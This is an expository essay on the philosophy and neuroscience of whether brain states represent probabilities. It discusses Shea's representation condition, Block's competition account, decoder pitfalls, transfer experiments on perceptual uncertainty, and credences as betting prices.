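A state carries correlational information about a condition if a system's being in that state changes the probability that the condition holds. The information is exploitable if a range of states correlates with a range of conditions for a single reason. For example, different neural states might correlate with different colours because of how the eye responds to light.

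The explanatory part of the condition excludes most correlations. The state must carry the information as one step in the system's processing, and its doing so must help explain how the task function became stable or why the system performs it so robustly. The explanation is unmediated if it does not depend on a more basic correlation. For example, when a frog catches a fly, the activity in its brain correlates with both the fly and a pattern of light. The correlation with the light helps the frog eat only because such patterns usually come from flies, so the activity represents the fly.

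Shea offers this as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, and limits it to unconscious states that are simpler than beliefs.

### A state that tracks precision

Suppose an observer sees equal numbers of faint and clear gratings. As in the earlier example, tilts cluster around 10 degrees with a variance of 1, and the measurements have a variance of 3 for faint gratings and 1/3 for clear ones. A neural state rises with the precision of the measurement, and a later process uses it to set the measurement's weight, which is a quarter for faint gratings and three-quarters for clear ones.

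The average squared error of the observer's estimates is then 0.5. Without the state, the observer would have to give every measurement the same weight. The best single weight, three-eighths, gives an average squared error of 0.625. If learning rewards accuracy, this difference helps explain why the observer's brain came to use the state as it does.

The state therefore seems to meet Shea's condition. Accurate estimation is the task function, and the state's correlation with precision holds across a range of levels. The state also correlates with contrast, but this helps the observer only because contrast goes along with precision, so the explanation in terms of precision is the unmediated one. If contrast rose without making the measurements more precise, giving them more weight would make the estimates worse.

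This makes Shea's condition more lenient than source invariance. A state that responded only to contrast could represent precision, much as a state that responds to small moving patches of light can represent flies.

Gross argues that the states suggested by experiments on orientation in the visual cortex would also qualify, if the results hold up. These states appear to carry information about how probable the sensory activity is given each possible tilt. Because they correlate with whole distributions and not just with single conditions, Shea's requirement has to be extended to cover them, which Shea accepts.

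### What a defender of Block could say

A defender of Block could reject Shea's condition as too easy to meet. If a plant had evolved a chemical signal for variable soil, the signal would probably meet the condition, and the defender could argue that meeting it therefore shows only sensitivity, not representation. Gross replies that anyone who rejects the condition should offer another one that the visual states don't meet.

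The philosopher Tyler Burge's account is an obvious candidate, since Block accepts central parts of it. In *Reply to Block* (2014), Burge says that the earliest sensory states correlate with features of the environment, and have the function of doing so, but are not perceptual because they lack accuracy conditions, the standards for whether a state represents the world correctly. For Burge, the mark of perceptual representation is a constancy mechanism, which lets a system identify a feature as the same despite changes in the signals it receives. Colour constancy, for example, makes a red apple look red in both sunlight and shade.

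It is unclear whether the brain has constancy mechanisms for probabilities. But Gross points out that, on Burge's view, information can become representational by being linked to a representation of something else. For instance, people have no constancy mechanism for time, yet someone who sees a red apple also perceives that it is there now. The information about time is representational because it comes with a representation of colour and later processes use it. The primary visual cortex already has constancy for tilt, so information about uncertainty that comes with a representation of tilt could be representational in the same way.

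The defender can still reply that a state that represents tilt may also carry information about contrast, and that perhaps the brain uses that information rather than the uncertainty. Whether it does depends on how later processes use the state, and we can't settle that from Burge's account alone.

Block instead describes the visual system in terms of competition. A grating activates neurons tuned to many different tilts, and these neurons compete until one interpretation wins. On this view, a process that seems to monitor uncertainty may just be monitoring how close the competition is. Block compares the neurons to wrestlers. The strongest and most skilful wrestler will probably win, but nothing in the match represents that probability.

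Gross thinks this alternative faces a dilemma. If later processes compute with degrees of competition exactly as they would with probabilities, Block has only changed the words. If they compute differently, Block needs to say how, so that researchers can compare the two models. The first half seems right, because a neural state could consist in competition among vehicles and still represent uncertainty as its content. The wrestlers represent no probabilities because nobody uses the closeness of their match to decide how far to trust anything. Block allows that the degree of competition could be an "implicit" representation of uncertainty, which raises the question of what an explicit one would be.

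### What the receiving processes contribute

In *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, Shea (2014) asks what makes a firing pattern represent a distribution, given that it would carry information about the distribution whether or not it represented it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had argued that facts about information are enough to determine the content of simple signals. Shea uses a model of monkeys judging motion to argue that these facts are not enough.

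The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random. They earned a reward for moving their eyes in the shared direction. In the model by the neuroscientist Jeffrey Beck and colleagues, activity in brain area MT represents the probability of each direction at that moment. A later area, LIP, adds up the spikes from MT over time and so represents the probability of each direction given all the evidence so far. The brain then works out the most probable direction and moves the eyes that way. If these neurons had the same response curves as those in the earlier population code, four moments with 16 spikes each would add up to 64, and the standard deviation would fall from 5 degrees to 2.5.

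The activity in LIP also correlates with the light reaching the eye, the firing in MT, the number of dots moving together and the direction in which the monkey is about to look. Shea argues that the activity represents the distribution because the monkey relies on the activity's relation to the distribution, and not on these other relations, to earn nearly as many rewards as possible. Those rewards shaped the circuit through learning, so they help determine what its activity represents.

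The need to explain success also rules out some interpretations. For example, Shea rejects the view that activity in MT is a very inaccurate representation of the direction that will earn a reward, because inaccurate representations would not explain why the monkey does so well.

Shea thinks that signals get their content from the function of the whole system rather than from the stage that receives them, so LIP does not determine what the activity in MT represents. The model supports this view, because LIP only adds spikes, and a circuit could do that for many purposes. The addition counts as pooling evidence only because the total guides a choice of direction and good choices earn rewards.

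This approach does not always give a definite answer. Every direction in the experiment earned the same reward, so a direction's probability rose and fell with its expected reward, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the reward. Other studies found that the size of the reward strongly affects neurons in LIP, so Shea suggests that their activity may represent expected reward. An experiment with unequal rewards could separate the two, because a less probable direction could then have a higher expected reward than a more probable one.

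### Assigned and implicit confidence

If a later process must do a lot of further work before it can use a state, the state may not contain the probability at all. To address this problem, Morrison (2023), in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, distinguishes confidence that a state assigns from confidence that is merely implicit in it. A state assigns confidence to a proposition only if both the proposition and the confidence are easily accessible for inference. Confidence is implicit if the system could use the state to make decisions, but only with further inferences and background information. Morrison is mainly interested in conscious experience, but the distinction applies equally to unconscious states.

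A barometer represents air pressure but assigns no confidence to rain. A meteorologist can use the reading to work out how likely rain is, so a degree of confidence in rain is implicit in the reading. Similarly, the cause of the Great Depression may be implicit in economic data scattered through thousands of books and articles. An economist would have to collect the data and work out the cause from them before anyone could use it for anything else.

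In the faint grating example, too, neurons that carried only the measurement and the contrast would leave the posterior implicit. A population code for the posterior comes much closer to assigning confidence, because a later neuron can compare two tilts using only a weighted sum of spikes.

Morrison accepts that the line between what is represented and what can only be inferred is blurred, even in language. The sentence "There are three rows of four dots" gives enough information to work out that there are twelve dots, but it is unclear whether it represents that number. The inference is easy, but there is no rule for how many easy inferences can separate a sentence from something it represents.

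The line is harder to draw in the brain. Speakers' intentions and the conventions of a language limit what a sentence can represent, but neurons have neither. Researchers also do not know which features of neural activity matter, such as the number of spikes per second or the intervals between them, or whether the relevant group contains one neuron or 10,000. For this reason, Morrison gives less weight to fMRI, in which each data point sums the activity of at least 10,000 neurons. Information spread over that many neurons may be no more accessible than the data in the economist's library.

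Powerful decoders make the readout fallacy more likely, because they can make a state seem to represent information that is only implicit in it. Suppose a person sees "2 + 2" and answers "4". A decoder could predict the answer from activity in the visual cortex even if that activity represented only the shapes of the symbols, because the decoder could do the sum itself. Similarly, a decoder with a built-in chess program could predict a grandmaster's next move from visual activity that represented only the positions of the pieces.

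A simple decoder adds less information to what it reads from the neurons. Morrison therefore recommends decoders that use little extra information and only operations neurons could plausibly carry out. They should also predict behaviour as accurately as possible from trial to trial, since this makes it more likely that researchers have found the information that drives it. Shea's 2014 paper similarly suggests that a link is direct enough if a weighted sum of firing rates can recover the content.

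The decoder's simplicity is only a guide, however. Neurons can do more than take weighted sums, so limiting decoders to weighted sums would miss codes that the brain can read. A simple decoder can also succeed with information that the brain ignores. Morrison says the best evidence would show later areas using the confidence to perform probabilistic inferences. He says neuroscientists are far from having this evidence, partly because nobody is sure which areas perform such inferences.

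### Why an effect on behaviour is not enough

Many researchers look for neural activity that correlates with a feature and also predicts how well people perform. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, argues that this combination of evidence can still produce both false positives and false negatives.

Even if the visual system did not represent mass, people could still judge an object's mass by reasoning from its texture, since rocky things tend to be heavier than papery ones. A decoder could use the visual activity for texture to predict mass, and its accuracy would correlate with people's performance. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that vision represents mass. They could make the same mistake about uncertainty. If people have learned to pass when a grating looks faint, activity that represents only contrast will predict both their error rates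 and their decisions to pass.

The combination can also miss real representations. People may ignore information that their visual system represents, or attend to something else. Some intermediate stages of vision, such as an estimate of an object's size before correction for distance, may never be directly available for decisions. A state could likewise represent uncertainty within the visual system but have little direct effect on what people report.

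Brooke-Wilson prefers a theory by the psychologists Randy Gallistel and Adam King, in which a representation depends on its relations to other representations. The theory requires a functional homomorphism, meaning that causal relations among brain states mirror relations among the things they represent. A brain that represents an object's mass should use that representation to predict other things, such as how far a pillow will sink when the object lands on it. Researchers would have better evidence that the brain represents mass if they could decode both the mass and the predicted dent than if they could decode only the mass.

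For uncertainty, the relations come from probability theory. In the earlier population code, adding the spikes from vision and touch gave the same result as multiplying the two distributions, so an operation on the neural activity matched an operation on the distributions it represented. A signal for contrast would not generally have this property. The proposal is a good way to find representations that do not directly affect behaviour, but researchers would still need to show that the brain performs the addition.

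In *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022) require that a representation correlate with what it represents, that it have a characteristic effect on behaviour, and that the behaviour serve a goal or purpose (teleology). This last requirement, which is missing from the combination that Brooke-Wilson criticises, makes error possible. Suppose a state always signals a variance of 1 when the true variance is 3. Without a purpose, one could say that this signal stands for a variance of 3. But if the state's purpose is to set the right weight for the measurement, it has misrepresented the variance, which explains why the observer is overconfident.

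Purposes can be hard to identify. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, a 2021 version of the paper, describes two approaches. One looks at what evolution or learning selected a component for. A heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, not to make a rhythmic sound. The other looks at how the component helps the system reach its present goals. The two approaches usually agree about simple cases, such as a worm's response to chemicals in its environment, but researchers still disagree about the purpose of the primary visual cortex. Some think it helps the brain recognise objects, some think it saves energy by coding scenes with few spikes, and others think it helps the brain deal with uncertainty.

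The 2021 version also required exclusivity, meaning that the behaviour should fail if the representation is missing. This differs from exclusive function, which concerns what else a state carries. The exclusivity requirement seems too strong. If two groups of neurons carried the same uncertainty and either was enough to guide behaviour, neither would be exclusive. That redundancy is no reason to deny that they represent uncertainty.

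### Changing the state directly

To test whether the brain uses a state, Pohl and colleagues recommend changing the neural activity while keeping the stimulus and task the same. Otherwise, some unrecorded process might be driving both the activity and the behaviour. In one experiment they cite, researchers stimulated MT neurons that preferred a particular direction, and monkeys became more likely to report motion in that direction. In another, stimulating LIP changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction. Pohl and colleagues take this as a sign that LIP represents the strength of the evidence about motion. But stimulation that pushed the monkey towards one response might also change how quickly it responded.

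To show that a brain uses a state as a signal of uncertainty, experimenters would have to change the state without changing the measurement. Suppose the observer sees a faint grating, and stimulation changes the measurement variance that the state signals from 3 to 1/3. The measurement's weight should then rise from a quarter to three-quarters. The table shows the predicted estimates.

| Measurement | Estimate without stimulation | Estimate with stimulation |
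|---|---|---|
| 6° | 9° | 7° |
| 10° | 10° | 10° |
| 14° | 11° | 13° |

The same stimulation should lower some estimates, raise others and leave some unchanged, depending on the measurement. Stimulating neurons that represent a particular tilt would instead tend to pull estimates towards that tilt.

The middle row allows a further test, in which the observer plays the earlier game with the ten-point penalty but must now either declare that the tilt is below 11 degrees or pass. With a measurement of 10, the posterior probability that the tilt is above 11 is about 12 percent, so the observer should pass. With stimulation, that probability falls to about 2 percent, so the observer should declare. The best estimate is 10 degrees either way, so a change in the estimate could not explain a change in the choice.

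This pattern would rule out a state that has no effect and one that represents only tilt, but not one that represents contrast. An observer who had learned to trust high-contrast gratings would respond the same way if the stimulation changed a contrast signal. Researchers should therefore also ask for judgments of contrast. If the stimulated grating seemed to have more contrast, the state might be a contrast signal that the brain uses to set the weight.

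Such experiments would be difficult with present methods. To change only the precision in a population code, an experimenter would have to multiply every neuron's firing by the same factor. Adding the same number of spikes to each neuron would generally shift the estimate as well. Baker, Lansdell and Kording note that most interventions are too coarse to change one component of a representation without changing the rest.

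## Using a state as a probability rather than as a rule of thumb

An observer can make good use of an uncertainty signal without treating it as a probability. Suppose a neural state has a value, a, that rises as a grating gets harder to see, and the brain follows a rule that Lippl and colleagues use as an example:

estimate = a/(1 + a) × usual tilt + 1/(1 + a) × measurement

The observer relies more on the tilt that gratings usually have when the measurement is less reliable. Someone could arrive at this rule by trial and error, and it can be stated without mentioning priors, likelihoods or distributions. But it gives the posterior mean for both gratings. When the usual tilt is 10 degrees and the measurement is 14, the rule gives 3/4 × 10 + 1/4 × 14 = 11 degrees for the faint grating, where a is 3, and 13 degrees for the clear grating, where a is 1/3.

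The answers match because the rule is equivalent to Bayes' rule for a Gaussian prior with variance 1 and Gaussian measurement error with variance a. It is unclear whether an observer who follows the rule represents probabilities or just has a number that sets the measurement's weight.

### Almost any computation fits some generative model

Lippl and colleagues call the general problem model indeterminacy. For almost any computation, researchers can find a generative model that makes it count as probabilistic inference. For example, averaging ten measurements of a car's speed gives the most probable speed if the errors are Gaussian and every speed is equally likely beforehand, so even simple averaging counts as inference under that model.

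The same goes for methods that look for the estimate with the lowest cost. For the faint grating, the cost of an estimate t might be:

(t − 14)²/6 + (t − 10)²/2

The left-hand term is a loss, which grows as the estimate moves away from the measurement. The right-hand term is a penalty for unusual tilts. Their total is lowest at 11 degrees. To turn the terms into probabilities, we raise e to the power of minus each one. The loss becomes a Gaussian likelihood with a variance of 3, the penalty becomes a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1, and the estimate with the lowest total becomes the most probable tilt.

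This works for any loss or penalty that produces a curve with a finite area. If the penalty were |t − 10|, for example, the prior would be a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The best estimate for a measurement of 14 would still be 11. For a measurement of 12, it would be 10 instead of the 10.5 given by the original penalty, though both estimates are correct under their own priors.

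A similar result holds for decisions. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, shows that under some technical conditions every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules. This covers most sensible rules, but also some that ignore the evidence. For example, an observer who always answers "left" without looking at the grating is following the best rule for someone who is already certain that every grating leans left.

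Examining the steps of the computation doesn't show whether a circuit uses a state as a probability or as a rule of thumb. A circuit that gradually adjusts its estimate to lower a cost makes the same adjustments as one moving towards the peak of a posterior.

Haefner and colleagues hold that neural activity represents a distribution if there is a mapping between the two and later computations follow the rules of probability under that mapping. Almost any representation will meet this definition if researchers can choose the generative model after seeing the computation. Some supporters of Bayesian theories welcome that result because they think every objective is ultimately about probability. Lippl and colleagues accept that this view is consistent, but they point out that a non-probabilistic account could make all the same predictions.

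### Why optimal behaviour is the wrong test

One response is to allow only the generative model that matches the true statistics of the task. An observer would then count as using probabilities only if they behaved optimally.

However, a neural state can represent probabilities without producing optimal behaviour, because a posterior can be correct given an observer's assumptions even when those assumptions are wrong, as with the overconfident observer described earlier. Scientists also analyse data with statistical models they know to be wrong, and people still regard these models as probabilistic. Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear what behaviour would be optimal.

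Optimal behaviour is not sufficient either, because a flexible learner can find the best response to each situation through practice. Maloney and Mamassian (2009) show in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* that a process that hardly resembles Bayesian inference can still combine perceptual cues almost optimally. One example is a look-up table that stores a separate response for each combination of prior and measurement noise.

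Another response is to require complicated distributions, such as ones with several peaks. These help show how much of a distribution the brain represents, but probability theory applies equally well to simple distributions. Lippl and colleagues add that any continuous distribution over a single quantity is a transformed Gaussian, so it is hard to say what makes a distribution complicated.

A network may not use a state as a probability even if its designers defined it as one. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as an image, into a few hidden quantities and then reconstructs the input. Its designers define the hidden state as a probability distribution over those quantities. But Lippl and colleagues note that the distribution may serve only to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely, since other ways of preventing this can work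 about as well.

### Predicting behaviour in a new task

Lippl and colleagues propose using two tasks instead of one, because some generative model will fit whatever an observer does in the first. Researchers can use the first task to infer what the observer's model would have to be, then use that model to predict behaviour in the second. An observer who uses probabilities should behave as predicted, but there is no particular reason to expect this of an observer who relies on habits suited to the first task. Lippl and colleagues call success in this test probabilistic transfer.

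The test requires observers to be consistent but not necessarily accurate, so it can detect probabilistic inference even in someone whose assumptions about the world are wrong. Dutch book arguments have the same requirement for credences.

Some computations cannot provide such a test. Suppose an observer who follows the a/(1 + a) rule sees a grating of intermediate contrast for the first time, with a equal to 1. The rule gives 12 degrees, as Bayes' rule does, so the observer would handle a new level of uncertainty correctly without using probabilities. Combining cues has the same problem, because multiplying two likelihoods and adding two losses give the same best estimate. This also limits what the third-cue graft could have shown about neural networks. Lippl and colleagues therefore exclude cue combination, the use of priors and the search for the most probable value as tests, though all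 three can be part of probabilistic inference. They propose two other computations.

The first is marginalization, a term that Lippl and colleagues extend to finding the average of any function of an uncertain quantity:

E[f(x)] = Σ P(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

Each possible value of the function counts in proportion to its probability. Expected reward is an average of this kind.

Suppose a person learns to judge the area of square tiles in good light. The function is f(x) = x², so a tile with a side of 11 centimetres has an area of 121 square centimetres. The light then dims, and the person's posterior for the side has a mean of 11 and a variance of 25. The expected area is the square of the mean plus the variance, 121 + 25 = 146. For instance, if the side is equally likely to be 6 or 16, which gives the same mean and variance, the two possible areas are 36 and 256, and their average is 146.

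Someone who relied on a point estimate of 11 would square it and answer 121. The answer that minimises the average squared error is 146, but the person could not have learned from experience in good light to add the variance, 25. If the person adds the right amount at several levels of dimness, probability theory explains why, and it is hard to see what else would.

The other computation is a change of variables, which turns a distribution over one quantity into a distribution over another. If each value of x gives a different value of y, and g is the function that converts y back into x, then:

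p(y) = p(x) × |g′(y)|, where x = g(y)

The last factor is needed because the conversion stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. Suppose a car has to travel 110 metres, and an observer's posterior for its speed is a Gaussian with a mean of 10 metres per second and a variance of 5.5. Speeds from 9 to 10 are as probable as speeds from 10 to 11. The slower speeds correspond to times from 11 to 12.2 seconds and the faster ones to times from 10 to 11 seconds, so the faster speeds put the same probability into a shorter interval. The most probable travel time is 10 seconds, although dividing the distance by the most probable speed gives 11.

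Uncertainty about x can raise the expected value of a function of x while lowering its most probable value. Suppose x is Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and the function is eˣ. Applying the function to the mean gives 2.72. The expected value of eˣ is higher, at e^(1 + 0.25) = 3.49, and its most probable value is lower, at e^(1 − 0.5) = 1.65. An observer who uses probabilities should therefore give a higher answer when the task rewards the average and a lower one when it rewards the most probable value. A general habit of caution under uncertainty would not produce this pattern.

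### An opt-out followed by unequal rewards

Lippl and colleagues describe an experiment that would test marginalization. In the first task, people see a grating and an arrow, and judge whether the arrow is rotated clockwise or counterclockwise from the grating. The experimenters vary the contrast and the noise in the image. A correct answer earns a reward, but people can opt out and take a smaller, guaranteed one. In the second task, they cannot opt out, and a correct answer in one direction earns more than in the other. They learn the new rewards with only a few kinds of grating before seeing the full range.

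Suppose a correct answer in the first task earns 1 point and opting out earns 0.75. People should opt out whenever neither answer has a probability above 0.75. For a Gaussian posterior, this happens when the arrow is within about 0.67 standard deviations of the estimated tilt. In the second task, suppose a correct "clockwise" earns 9 points and a correct "counterclockwise" earns 1. People should then answer "clockwise" whenever its probability is above 0.1, even if the arrow seems to be up to 1.28 standard deviations counterclockwise. The table shows the predictions for three values of the standard deviation.

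| Standard deviation of the posterior | Task 1: opt out if the arrow is within | Task 2: answer "clockwise" until the arrow is this far counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 1.7° | 3.2° |
| 4° | 2.7° | 5.1° |
| 5° | 3.4° | 6.4° |

Suppose the correct standard deviation for a faint grating is 5 degrees, but a person opts out only when the arrow is within 2.7 degrees. The person seems overconfident, acting as if the standard deviation were 4 degrees. They should then switch at 5.1 degrees in the second task, rather than at 6.4. If they do, their behaviour is not optimal, but it is consistent with a single posterior.

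### What people do when conditions change

Maloney and Mamassian had already suggested testing whether people can do new tasks in familiar environments, or familiar tasks in new environments, without further learning. Researchers call success in such tests Bayesian transfer. The term overlaps with probabilistic transfer, but it also covers tests that someone could pass by using a rule like a/(1 + a).

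An experiment by Whiteley and Sahani (2008) comes closest to what Lippl and colleagues want. People judged which of two visual stimuli was shifted further to one side, and the two answers carried different rewards. They performed almost optimally, even though they got no immediate feedback that could have taught them the right response to each stimulus. Lippl and colleagues take this as evidence of marginalization.

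Later experiments mostly asked people to locate a hidden target. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe one by Sato and Kording from 2014. People first learned one prior with both reliable and unreliable cues. The prior then changed, and for 200 trials people saw it with only one kind of cue. When the other kind returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight than before, even though a look-up table would have had no entry for that cue with the new prior.

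Kiryakova and colleagues made the task harder. In their first experiment, 26 people looked for an octopus hidden along a horizontal line, using eight dots scattered around its true position as a cue. White and black octopuses tended to appear in different places, and one colour's positions varied more than the other's. After 900 trials, the experimenters introduced dots that were twice as scattered as any before. For the more variable colour, an ideal observer would have reduced the weight it gave to the centre of the dots from about 0.85 to 0.58. But people gave the new dots no less weight than the most scattered of the earlier ones.

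In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one colour's positions varied more than the other's. People now relied less on the new dots, but still much more than an ideal observer would. A third experiment included all the levels of scatter from the start, and people still relied on the dots too much, so poor transfer was not the only problem.

Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, tried to separate failures of transfer from mistaken estimates of uncertainty. Their participants used five dots to find a coin in a pond. The researchers used each person's earlier answers to estimate how variable that person thought the coin's position and the dots were. They then predicted how much the person's weight on the dots should change under a new combination of coin and dot variability. The transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted change. If the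 weight should fall by 0.5 but falls by only 0.25, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the person transferred as a Bayesian observer with the same estimates would, and 0 means no transfer.

In one experiment, people learned two priors, either one after the other or mixed together. Lin and colleagues expected the mixed version to be more demanding and to reduce transfer, but scores were close to 0.5 in both groups. A second experiment compared new levels of scatter that lay between those people had already seen with levels that lay beyond them. Typical scores were about 0.85 for the levels in between and 0.35 to 0.4 for those beyond, but varied a lot from person to person. The researchers repeated both experiments with new participants and found much the same pattern.

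These results are evidence against simple look-up tables, since people transferred to some extent, but they are weaker evidence that people used probabilities. Lippl and colleagues object that Sato and Kording used Gaussian distributions and squared error, so the best answer was also the most probable value. The octopus and coin tasks have the same weakness, because the best place to search is the peak of a Gaussian posterior. Someone who used the a/(1 + a) rule could have scored a perfect 1.

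Lin and colleagues also describe the reverse test, which changes the distributions but not the best policy. A prior variance of 1 and a measurement variance of 3 give the measurement a weight of a quarter, and so do variances of 2 and 6. If the experimenters switched from one pair to the other, people who had learned only the weight could carry on as before, but people who had learned the distributions should get worse for a while as they learned the new ones.

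### Uncertainty about one thing or about everything

Koblinger and colleagues are more positive about behavioural evidence that the brain represents probabilities at all. They cite experiments in which people or monkeys adapted to new rewards, and others in which people combined sources of information they had never combined before. In another study, people searched for objects at very different light levels and adjusted their eye movements almost optimally. Nobody rewards individual eye movements, so it would be difficult to learn a separate strategy for each light level.

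Koblinger and colleagues find that behavioural evidence for a fully Bayesian system is lacking. Such a system would represent uncertainty about everything in its generative model, whether or not the current task required it. The alternative is a task-dependent system, which represents uncertainty only about the quantity that matters for the decision. A person looking for a bicycle at a crowded station, for instance, might represent uncertainty only about where it is, or also about the colours and shapes of all the bicycles in view.

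To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters can show several items, make some harder to see than others, and reveal only afterwards which item people must judge. In 2021, Koblinger and colleagues knew of only two suitable studies. In both, people seemed to keep track of their uncertainty about several items at once.

But neither study showed that people represented how these uncertainties were connected. For example, shading that makes an object look convex can make it look concave once the viewer learns that the light comes from below. A fully Bayesian system would represent shape and lighting together, so that evidence about one changed the probabilities for the other. Koblinger and colleagues suggest testing for this by asking people to judge the colours of objects as the lighting slowly changes, and occasionally revealing the colour of the light.

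A task-dependent system would still represent probabilities, so the shortage of evidence for fully Bayesian systems is no reason to deny that the brain represents them. But that shortage leaves open how widely the brain uses them.

### Could a flexible heuristic transfer as well?

The arrow experiment doesn't rule out a rule of thumb, because every margin in the table is proportional to the standard deviation. Suppose a person's uncertainty signal is twice as strong for faint gratings as for clear ones. After learning a margin of 3.2 degrees with clear gratings, the person could double it to 6.4 degrees for faint ones. This rule would transfer perfectly without any calculation of probabilities.

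Researchers could make the test harder by using posteriors with different shapes, so that margins do not all grow by the same factor. They could also use several functions. The tile task is particularly useful because training in good light does not show how much to add for uncertainty. Lippl and colleagues accept that transfer comes in degrees and that each additional task rules out more heuristics.

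People may also have more flexible shortcuts than a look-up table. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025) reports that reusing successful past solutions explained people's choices in new tasks better than planning with a full model of the environment. That research did not concern sensory uncertainty, but it shows that people can do well in a new task without working everything out afresh. Someone who already knew to favour the better-paid answer when unsure could reuse that strategy in the arrow experiment.

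Measuring how quickly a system learns can reveal such differences. Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 small neural networks to compute 2x + 2, which a network could do by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 and then doubling the result. The researchers reasoned that a network that doubles first should learn 4x + 2, which requires one change, more easily than 4x + 4, which requires two. A network that adds first should find 4x + 4 easier. Using six such pairs of new functions, they classified 13 networks as doubling first and 54 as adding first. They could not reliably distinguish the two groups by performance, activations or weights.

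This makes transfer a promising test where decoders fail. But Morrison and colleagues also discuss a network built so that transfer and an inspection of its parts suggest different algorithms. They consider whether transfer itself determines which algorithm a network uses. Anyone who thinks a representation must be an identifiable state inside the system will want evidence beyond transfer.

If a heuristic gave the right answers for every function and every shape of posterior, it would differ from probabilistic inference only in name. Gross makes a similar point about degrees of competition that work exactly like probabilities. Heuristics are hard to rule out because experiments can cover only a few tasks, and a heuristic may happen to work in all of them.

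### What a failure to transfer means

A person may fail a transfer test for reasons unrelated to whether they represent probabilities. They may not have learned the prior or understood the rewards. They may also misjudge their own uncertainty, and *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) supports this possibility for hearing. A person who always underestimates their uncertainty by the same proportion could still pass a test based on their own estimates.

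The octopus experiments show how hard failures can be to interpret. Kiryakova and colleagues could explain much of people's excessive reliance on the dots with a model that weighted the dots only by the internal noise in using them. On this model, people allowed for their uncertainty about where the centre of the dots was, but not for the distance between that centre and the octopus.

Lin and colleagues compared their results with three non-Bayesian models. One relied only on the dots, one learned a direct mapping from scatter to weight, and one compared the dots with remembered coin positions. The Bayesian model fitted best, even though people transferred only partially. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn an approximation to the posterior that works well within the range of their experience but less well outside it.

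This explanation is plausible, but it could excuse almost any failure. If researchers can call every wrong answer a poor approximation, the test has the same problem as the original definition. They need to specify the approximation before they see the results, and one way is to base it on a neural code. In a sampling code, a circuit can apply a function to each sample and average the results. Squaring the eight sampled tilts from the earlier example and averaging them gives 121.7, very close to the correct 121.75. In a distributed distributional code, transfer should be good for functions that a weighted sum of the neurons' response curves can match, and poor for others. Circuits that use probabilistic population codes can learn to marginalize, but Lippl and colleagues say it is unclear how they would extend this to new levels of uncertainty. A pattern of successes and failures expected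 from one of these codes would be better evidence than a score of 0.5 alone.

### States whose uncertainty never varies

Probabilistic transfer also excludes some states that might represent probabilities. Suppose a system always represents distance with a margin of 10 percent, such as 9 to 11 metres on one occasion and 13.5 to 16.5 metres on another. Lippl and colleagues argue that nobody could distinguish this state from a point estimate of 10 or 15 metres, because later processes might add the margin themselves.

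In the tile example, if the variance were always 25, a person could learn to square the estimated side and add 25, as they might learn any other formula. We couldn't check whether they were averaging over a distribution, because we would have no new level of uncertainty to test them on.

This may be too pessimistic if experimenters explain the new task instead of letting people learn it by trial and error. Suppose a person's standard deviation for tilt is always 5 degrees. Researchers could infer this from the person's choices about opting out, then explain the unequal rewards and predict a margin of 6.4 degrees on the first trials. A correct prediction would be some evidence that the person treats the tilt as uncertain, but it would not show whether the sensory state carries the uncertainty or a later process supplies it.

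Lippl and colleagues exclude states with fixed uncertainty because they want a theory that experiments can test, but they do not deny that such states can be probabilistic. A forecaster who gives every temperature as plus or minus 2 degrees, for example, is still expressing uncertainty. Probabilistic transfer is therefore more convincing as evidence that a system uses a state as a probability than as a definition of such use.

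## Comparison with credences in formal epistemology

Philosophers asked what it takes for a person to have a degree of belief long before neuroscientists looked for probabilities in the brain. Formal epistemologists, who study belief and evidence with mathematical tools, call a degree of belief a credence and usually model it as a number from 0 to 1. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, reports a credence of about 0.8 in going to the gym later in the day and one of about 0.9999 in the sun rising tomorrow. Jackson believes both, so belief alone does not capture the difference in confidence.

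A credence is a believer's degree of confidence, so it can differ from an event's objective chance. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla gives the example of a biased coin with a 0.3 objective chance of landing heads. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads.

### Credences as betting prices

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti connected credences with bets. On the betting interpretation, as Jackson states it, your credence in a claim is n if and only if you would buy or sell, for n units of utility, a bet that pays 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and small sums of money can stand in for it. If you would pay at most 80 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, your credence in rain is 0.8. De Finetti thought credences were nothing more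 than such behaviour, while Ramsey treated bets as a way to measure them.

However, a person can have credences without having betting prices. Jackson describes an example from *What are degrees of belief?*, a 2007 paper by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. A Zen Buddhist monk looks across a valley at a mountain and believes that it is Everest and not K2. The monk has no preferences about anything, so no bet on the mountain would be attractive or unattractive.

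Betting on a claim can also affect whether it is true. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's credence in a claim may therefore differ from their credence that it would be true if they bet on it. For example, someone might be 90 percent sure that they won't gamble today, but they should pay nothing for a bet that they won't gamble, because buying it would make them lose.

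Experiments on animals face both problems. An experimenter who lets a monkey pass up a large, risky reward for a small, certain one is in effect offering it a bet. A monkey that is no longer thirsty may not care which option it gets, yet its visual cortex could still represent how uncertain the tilt of a grating is. The prospect of a reward might also make the monkey look harder at the grating, which would change the uncertainty the bet is meant to measure.

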